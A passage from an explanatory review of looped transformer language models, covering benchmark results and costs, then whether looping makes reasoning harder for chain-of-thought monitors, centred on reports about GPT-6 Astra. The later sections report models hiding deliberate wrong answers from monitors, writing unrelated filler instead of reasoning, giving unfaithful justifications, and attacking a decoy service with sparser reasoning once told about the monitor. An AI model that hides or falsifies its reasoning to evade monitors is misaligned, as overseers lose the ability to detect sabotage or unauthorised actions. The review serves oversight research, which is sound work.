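| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

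Looped models outperform the equal-parameter model on every measure. With four layers, a looped model closes about half of the gap between the equal-parameter model and the 24-layer model on closed-book questions and three-quarters of it on math problems, and it outperforms the 24-layer model on the primitives. This fits the idea that recalling facts depends on the number of parameters, while reasoning depends on depth.

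The advantage in mathematics is less certain. Saunshi and colleagues also tried a model with 12 stored layers that loops only the middle four, which gives the same effective depth of 24. It had better perplexity and recall than the model that loops all 12, but it scored lower on the math problems (28.3% versus 34.3%).

Another of their experiments suggests that the weights don't have to be shared exactly. They trained the 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between successive four-layer blocks, which made the blocks nearly identical. Perplexity hardly changed, at 7.38, while scores rose to 36.4% on math problems and 57.2% on the primitives. Closed-book recall also rose slightly. Reasoning may therefore benefit from a tendency to repeat similar operations, which an ordinary model can learn while keeping separate weights.

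### Huginn from one loop to 32

Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with random loop counts, improves as it runs more loops, and its scores level off sooner on easy tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Geiping and colleagues measured 84.8% with four loops, 93.6% with 16 and 93.5% with 32. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, the score was still rising, from 29.2% with 16 loops to 31.4% with 32. On GSM8K, where the model also wrote out its steps, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 42.1% with 32.

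These comparisons run one model at different loop counts, so they don't show how an ordinary model would have done. To test that, Geiping and colleagues trained a version of Huginn that has the same number of parameters but runs the block only once. After each model had trained on 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the single-pass version scored 2.2%. However, the developers estimate that Huginn takes roughly nine times as much computation per token to train, about as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

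Geiping and colleagues also argue that Huginn stores fewer facts but reasons well about facts it is given. When they supplied a relevant fact with each OpenBookQA question, Huginn's score rose 11.0 points, from 38.2% to 49.2%. But two of the ordinary models in the same test gained more, including Pythia-12B with 12.6 points, so this result is weak evidence for an effect of looping.

### Ouro at 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters

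Ouro has had far more training than Huginn, with 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller version loops 24 layers four times. Zhu and colleagues made the larger one by duplicating those layers partway through training, which gives 48 layers, also looped four times. They compared both with ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
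| MMLU | 67.4% | 62.5% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0% | 53.5% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 25.8% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |

These results are strong for the models' parameter counts but less remarkable for the amount of computation used. Four loops of a 1.4-billion-parameter model take roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with five billion parameters, and the larger Ouro takes about as much as one with ten billion. Each Ouro therefore uses more computation per token than the Qwen3 model it roughly matches.

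The training data also differ. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but the last stage of Ouro's pretraining included many questions with worked answers. These may explain part of Ouro's large lead on MATH-500, and nobody trained an ordinary model on the same data to measure how much.

A controlled experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence of what looping changes. They trained small models to memorize invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, then estimated how much information the weights held. Ordinary models and models looped four times both stored about two bits per parameter, so looping did not help them remember more.

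### Different loop counts for different tokens

A model could save computation by looping less on tokens that are easier to predict. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a small network called a router chooses a loop count for each token. In one experiment, the best learned router averaged 39.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 38.7% for random assignment, and also predicted text better. The worst learned router averaged 37.2%, which is lower than random assignment.

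The imbalance score of the router with the lowest prediction loss implies that it gave about 93% of tokens the same loop count. If that was the highest count, its advantage may come from using more computation rather than from picking out the hard tokens. A router that gave about 62% of tokens the same count had almost the same loss, which is stronger evidence for the method.

### How much is an extra loop worth?

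Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of an extra loop by training 116 models with different sizes, loop counts and amounts of text. In the main experiment, every model had an effective depth of 20. The two layers at each end ran once, and the middle 16 were either separate layers or a block of eight, four or two layers run two, four or eight times, respectively. Models of the same width therefore used almost the same computation per token.

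They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of training text and an effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

N_once counts the weights that run once, N_rec counts those in the looped block, and r is the loop count. If φ were 1, looping a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra loops would be useless. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. In units of one block with its own weights, this gives:

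| Loops | Value of all loops | Value added by the last loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 0.16 |

A second loop is thus worth 38% of a new block, and a fourth loop is worth 23%, although each takes as much computation as a new block. By this formula, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

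Looped models had higher perplexity than ordinary models when trained with the same amount of computation, using the best model size for each loop count. The gap was 3 to 6% with two loops, 5 to 8% with four and 9 to 13% with eight. In a pair of runs with about 20 times more computation than the largest in the main experiment, the four-loop model's perplexity was still about 6% higher.

The value of φ depends on the design. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38, although the models' loss improved because each training step used less compute, which let them train on more text. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the hidden state between loops and mix them, raised φ to 0.65. A better connection between loops can evidently recover much of what weight sharing loses.

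Prairie and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with Parcae, but they hold the number of parameters fixed. They find that, as the training budget grows, it helps to increase loops and training text together. This suits a developer whose main limit is memory for weights. The resulting model is slower to use, a slowdown that Schwethelm and colleagues avoid by holding effective depth fixed. Prairie and colleagues also find that extra loops at test time bring rapidly diminishing returns.

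Neither formula shows whether looping improves reasoning more than text prediction. Schwethelm and colleagues also tested models on math word problems and reasoning primitives, but found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models. Their models may have been too small to show one.

### Adding loops to a trained model

Developers can also start from an ordinary model that has already learned its facts. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted pretrained models into looped ones and trained them further, raising the average loop count gradually to save computation. When the original models were also trained further with the same computation, the converted models did better on mathematics. This is one of the few equal-computation comparisons that favour looping, though it counts only the computation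 after pretraining.

The conversion splits the model's layers into a beginning, a middle that will loop and an end. The middle layers have never received their own output as input, so looping them without further training may fail. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) inserts a small adapter that merges the middle layers' last output with the output of the first layers. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) also treats this mismatch as a central problem, along with preserving the original model's abilities. To preserve those abilities, McLeish and colleagues use a penalty that keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026). *LoopCoder* (2026) applies the conversion to programming, folding an ordinary model's layers into a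 looped block before further pretraining.

### Time and memory

Loops must run one after another, so the time to generate a token grows with the loop count. In *StateLoop* (2026), a 1.4-billion-parameter model took 121 milliseconds per token with four loops and 152 with five.

Looping also increases the memory needed to store keys and values. For each token, the smaller Ouro stores 2,048 numbers each for keys and values in every one of its 24 layers, on each of four loops. At two bytes per number, a text of 32,768 tokens takes about 26 gigabytes of memory, while the model's weights take less than three. An ordinary model with 96 separate layers of this kind would also need 26 gigabytes for keys and values, but one with 24 layers would need only 6.4.

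Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can discard most of this store while generating text. Keeping only the keys and values from the last loop left GSM8K accuracy at 78.9% and lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only those from the first loop reduced GSM8K accuracy to 18.7%. The saving doesn't carry over to processing the prompt, where sharing keys and values between loops lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than ten points.

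Several methods from late 2026 speed up text generation in looped models by guessing ahead. An early loop often gives a usable prediction, so the model can start on later tokens before it has finished the current one, then check its guesses with the full number of loops. *CopyLoop* (Du and Chung, 2026) also guesses by copying earlier phrases from the text. It made base models 3.0 to 10.7 times faster and models trained to write long reasoning 2.7 to 3.5 times faster. *Meet the Future Halfway* (2026) reports average speed-ups of 3.75 to 7.97 times when the model always picks the most probable token, and 2.63 to 4.36 times when it samples. For long texts, *LoopCache* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 5.12 times.

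These figures compare looped models with their own slow decoding, so they don't show that looped models are faster than ordinary ones, which can also guess ahead. Speed also depends on the software. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) found that even plain decoding of the smaller Ouro was 32% faster in the paper's own program than in a widely used one.

Another approach changes the model so that different tokens can be at different loops at the same time. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tested this in models with up to a billion parameters. The version that could overlap its loops in this way generally did better than plain looping, but a similar version that had to run its loops in sequence predicted text best.

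### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation for looped models because they must generate many long answers, with several loops for each token. Variable loop counts are also a practical problem because the usual fast software is designed for models in which every token takes the same path. Zhu and colleagues tried to imitate Ouro's early exits by running all four loops and then choosing an earlier prediction, but this did not improve the model. Training with exactly four loops did not improve it either. They suspect that models of this size had little left to gain after extensive training on worked solutions.

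*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) had more success with RLTT, the method that gives every loop credit for a correct answer. After RLTT training, the larger Ouro scored 26.7% on AIME 2026, a competition mathematics test, while Qwen3 4B scored 3.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Ouro used 2.63 times as much computation per token. The comparison probably exaggerates Ouro's lead, because Zhu and colleagues measured 51.3% for Qwen3 4B on AIME 2025. The 3.3% score probably reflects a different version of the model or a tighter limit on answers.

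### Mixture-of-Loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, who are a different team from Ouro's, remove the delay by changing what one loop passes to the next. In their main model, U-MoLT, only the first half of the layers loop:

1. The first loop processes the text and produces an output for each token.
2. The second loop starts again from the original embeddings. Each token can read keys and values made from the first loop's output at earlier tokens, but not from its own.
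3. The second half of the layers uses the result to predict the next token.

No token's computation depends on its own result from the previous loop, so during generation the model can run each new token through the layers just once, using the results stored for earlier tokens. Those results were computed from still earlier ones, so results still pass through the layers repeatedly as the text grows.

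In a test of models with 113 million parameters, an ordinary model took 1.00 seconds to generate 64 tokens from a 4,096-token prompt, and the same model looped twice took 1.97 seconds. U-MoLT took 1.47 seconds with two full loops and 1.00 seconds with the single-pass method. In a separate test, the single-pass method predicted text as well as two full loops did.

The larger models trained on 400 billion tokens. Each U-MoLT below ran two full loops, and the ordinary models use the OLMo3 design:

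| Size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, U-MoLT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, U-MoLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 15.64 | 14.86 | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 13.86 | 13.15 | 61.2% | 62.6% |
| 3 billion, 660 million active per token | 13.99 | 13.24 | 60.1% | 62.2% |

Looping consistently improves perplexity, but the comparison matches the models on parameters and training text, not on computation. In the small models, training with two loops took about twice as much arithmetic per token. If the same is true here, the looped 700-million-parameter model took about as much computation to train as the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is clearly better on both measures.

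The team also reports that the smaller U-MoLT needed only 233 billion tokens to match the ordinary model trained on 400 billion. But each token takes twice as much computation, so the training used as much as the ordinary model would need for 466 billion tokens. The team also converted an existing model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. After training on 100 billion more tokens, the converted model had an average loss of 2.480, compared with 2.496 for the original design trained on the same extra text. This comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation per token.

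### Running past the trained loop count

More loops than in training rarely help these models. Ouro trained with four loops for most of its pretraining, and Zhu and colleagues ran it with up to eight. The "Thinking" versions had extra training on worked solutions and write out long reasoning:

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B-Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B-Thinking | AIME 2024, 2.6B-Thinking |
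|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 2.2% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.7% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 71.6% | 76.4% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 72.3% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 66.8% | 39.3% | 39.0% |

The fifth loop raises the smaller Thinking model's score by less than a point. The larger model loses nearly half of its OlympiadBench score by the eighth loop. Long answers may make this drop worse, since the effects of slightly poorer predictions can add up over thousands of tokens.

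Developers can make a looped model more accurate by using predictions from the loops it already runs. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the last loop's prediction with an earlier loop's and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. This raised the larger Thinking model's score on AIME 2024 from 61.9% to 73.3% without any training.

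### Deeper problems or better averages?

None of the benchmark scores above separates problems by recursion depth. The reasoning primitives come closest, but their hardest form, "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", takes only two steps, from d to b and from b to 2. The looped models' high scores there show that they follow short references well, but do not show whether they can follow chains of ten steps.

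Mathematics tests involve more steps, but Huginn and the Thinking models write those steps out. A higher score may therefore mean that each written step is more reliable, rather than that the loops are following a longer chain of steps.

The closest test of nested problems comes from Zhu and colleagues' work on Ouro. They trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, with no written steps. Among models with an effective depth of 12, twelve separate layers got 34.8% on expressions with 24 operations, six layers looped twice got 35.1%, and three layers looped four times got 92.2%. Looping can thus help a great deal, even compared with a model that has the same effective depth and four times as many layers. But the training data included expressions just as long, and the test sorted them by number of operations rather than levels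 of nesting. The test therefore shows that looping helped the models learn familiar problems, but doesn't show that it let them solve deeper ones.

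## Does looping make a model's reasoning harder to read?

Looping lets a model do more work before it writes anything, so people who monitor its written reasoning may see less of how it reached an answer. An ordinary transformer with the same effective depth has the same drawback, but loops make depth easier to add. The issue drew wide attention in September 2026, after a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops. Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it, but it is unclear whether looping is part of the reason.

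### What a monitor can miss

Developers monitor AI agents partly by having a person or another model read the chain of thought for signs of cheating, sabotage or unauthorized actions. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

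Monitoring works best when a model can't solve a problem without writing. If a calculation needs more dependent steps than the layers can perform in one pass, an ordinary transformer has to put some intermediate results into the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the amount of sequential work a model can do without writing any of it down. Loops increase this depth. LOTUS, for example, can solve school mathematics problems without writing any steps, so a monitor would have no text to read.

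A looped model can still write out its steps. Huginn did so on GSM8K, and Ouro's Thinking versions write long solutions. This contradicts Kahn's description of the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that the model uses recurrent depth and that this hides some or all of its reasoning. The article compared the design to Huginn's and added that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, according to the online analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

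According to Gizmodo, Greenblatt, who had tested how many steps language models can take without writing them out, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

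Pachocki called the reporting confused and wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

That reply neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping, which would confirm it, but the statements quoted in the article don't mention looping. So OpenAI stated the limit on depth, but the claim about loops comes from The Information. The figure of three or four loops in the online analysis is a guess based on Pachocki's statement.

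### Is twice the depth of GPT-4 a safe limit?

A looped model should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary model of the same effective depth. Greenblatt's remaining concern was that OpenAI might be able to keep the loop count low for now and raise it later with little or no extra training.

Published models give some reason to doubt that this would be easy. Ouro does best at or near the four loops it was trained with. The largest looped model the analysis mentions, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses two loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, another 2026 model, also runs its 22 layers only twice, because its developers found that more passes brought few gains for the extra computation. But a developer could train a model to use many loops from the start. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry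 standard.

Experts also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through readable words. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, so this rule would allow about 250 passes. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, argues that even a limit in the hundreds is no real limit. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth rules out little unless it is very low. For example, the pairing method described earlier can combine 1,024 functions in ten loops.

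A limit on loops per token may also not limit the depth of a whole answer. Huginn can save memory by letting early loops read keys and values from later loops at previous tokens. If a model with this design runs four loops per token, the fourth loop at one token can pass a result to the first loop at the next, and so on. Over 100 tokens, a result could go through 400 loops, even if the words themselves were irrelevant. It is unclear from Pachocki's statement whether the depth is for one token or for a whole answer.

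### Monitorability in the system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI):

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon for mathematics without written steps (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
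| Obeys instructions about its chain of thought (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Monitor detects deliberate wrong answers when the model is told to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The time horizon is how long people need for problems at the difficulty where the model solves half of them. AISI warns that Astra's time horizon may be overestimated if some of the problems were in its training data. The next two rows matter because a model that can control its chain of thought could use it to mislead a monitor. In the last row, the monitor reads only the chain of thought, and the model can normally answer the questions.

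When OpenAI did not ask Astra to evade monitoring, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought. Some were empty, and others left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more.

Astra still has to write out its reasoning for harder problems. While it worked on a programming task, OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. This suggests that Astra can't yet do long calculations entirely in its hidden states.

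OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But that doesn't explain why Astra can solve so much more without writing out its reasoning, something looping would be expected to help with.

By a rough calculation, even a modest increase in depth could matter. The online analysis cites experiments in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon without written steps. At that rate, doubling the depth would raise the horizon about sixfold, and Astra's horizon was 8.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was about as deep as GPT-4, an increase within Pachocki's limit could account for most of the change. However, Pachocki gave no depth for GPT-5.6 Sol, the experiments had several confounding factors, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

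Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers returned to the question in November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without written steps when the base model predicts text better, and after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Architecture can therefore affect monitorability, although this finding alone doesn't show that loops made the difference in Astra.

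### Do better models simply need to write less?

Sebastian Raschka, the author of a textbook on building language models, rejects the claim that looping hides a model's reasoning. In a short note, Raschka points out that repeating layers adds computation before the next token, just as adding ordinary layers does. If this means a looped model needs to write fewer steps, the same would be true of a larger ordinary model.

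In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka argues that a more capable model needs to write out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. For example, according to a summary accompanying Wallstreetcn's Chinese translation of the article, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens. Raschka accepts that Astra's monitorability has declined but sees no evidence that looping caused the decline.

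Raschka is right that a short chain of thought doesn't reveal a model's architecture. A chain can be shorter because the model avoids a mistake, in which case the monitor loses little, or because it takes a necessary step in its hidden states, where the monitor can't read it. AISI's test makes the second explanation more plausible for at least part of the change. Astra had no opportunity to write intermediate steps and still solved much harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, which fewer written mistakes can't explain.

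A larger ordinary model may also carry out steps without writing them down, so comparing looped models with larger ones doesn't remove the concern. A looped model's loop count is also easier to raise later than an ordinary model's depth. To find out how much looping itself contributes, researchers would need to train looped and ordinary models on the same data, with the same effective depth, and compare what each can do without writing out intermediate steps.

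### Written reasoning can also mislead

A long chain of thought can still mislead a monitor. In an example from the system card, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else in its chain of thought. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the correct answer. The question needs little more than recall, so Astra didn't need to write any steps.

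Unfaithful reasoning also appears without such instructions. When OpenAI tested Astra on a set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy service. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected every successful attack. When Astra received a message that described this monitor but didn't ask it to hide anything, it wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. Some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught every one.

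### Reading the hidden states

If less of the reasoning appears in text, developers will need other evidence, such as the model's actions or its hidden states. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read hidden states. Attempts to read the hidden states of looped models have had mixed results.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in Huginn with either of two decoders. One applied the output layer directly to the hidden state, and the other first passed the state through Huginn's final layers. The decoders also disagreed systematically from layer to layer within the looped block, so a monitor's results may depend on which decoder it uses.

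Wang and Reid got clearer results with their decoder, the Jacobian lens, but only after adapting it. With an ordinary transformer, the lens can estimate a hidden state's effect on the final layer. When they tried this on Ouro, the readout for the first three loops was punctuation. Estimating the effect on the end of each loop instead produced meaningful words, including "Italy" in the riddle about the boot-shaped country. A monitor designed for ordinary models could therefore miss reasoning that one adapted to looped models would detect.

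The boundary between loops causes the difficulty. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, the lens could still recover "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it could not recover the idea from the second loop to the third, even though both loops contained it. The lens approximates each change in the model's state with a single matrix, which can't capture how Ouro turns its state into something close to a prediction and back between loops.

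Training can make some states easier to read. At the ends of Ouro's first three loops, where training requires a usable prediction, the output layer's top choice matched the model's final choice up to 92% of the time. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, the two matched only 71% of the time, even though that layer is closer to the final output.

Asking a model about its reasoning may not work either. When Huginn had computed an idea itself, it put the idea into words 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never reported an idea that Wang and Reid had inserted. Ouro could report inserted ideas, an ability Wang and Reid link to its training at every loop. Even a reliable decoder may not recover every step, because small looped models sometimes reach the right answer without representing all the intermediate results.
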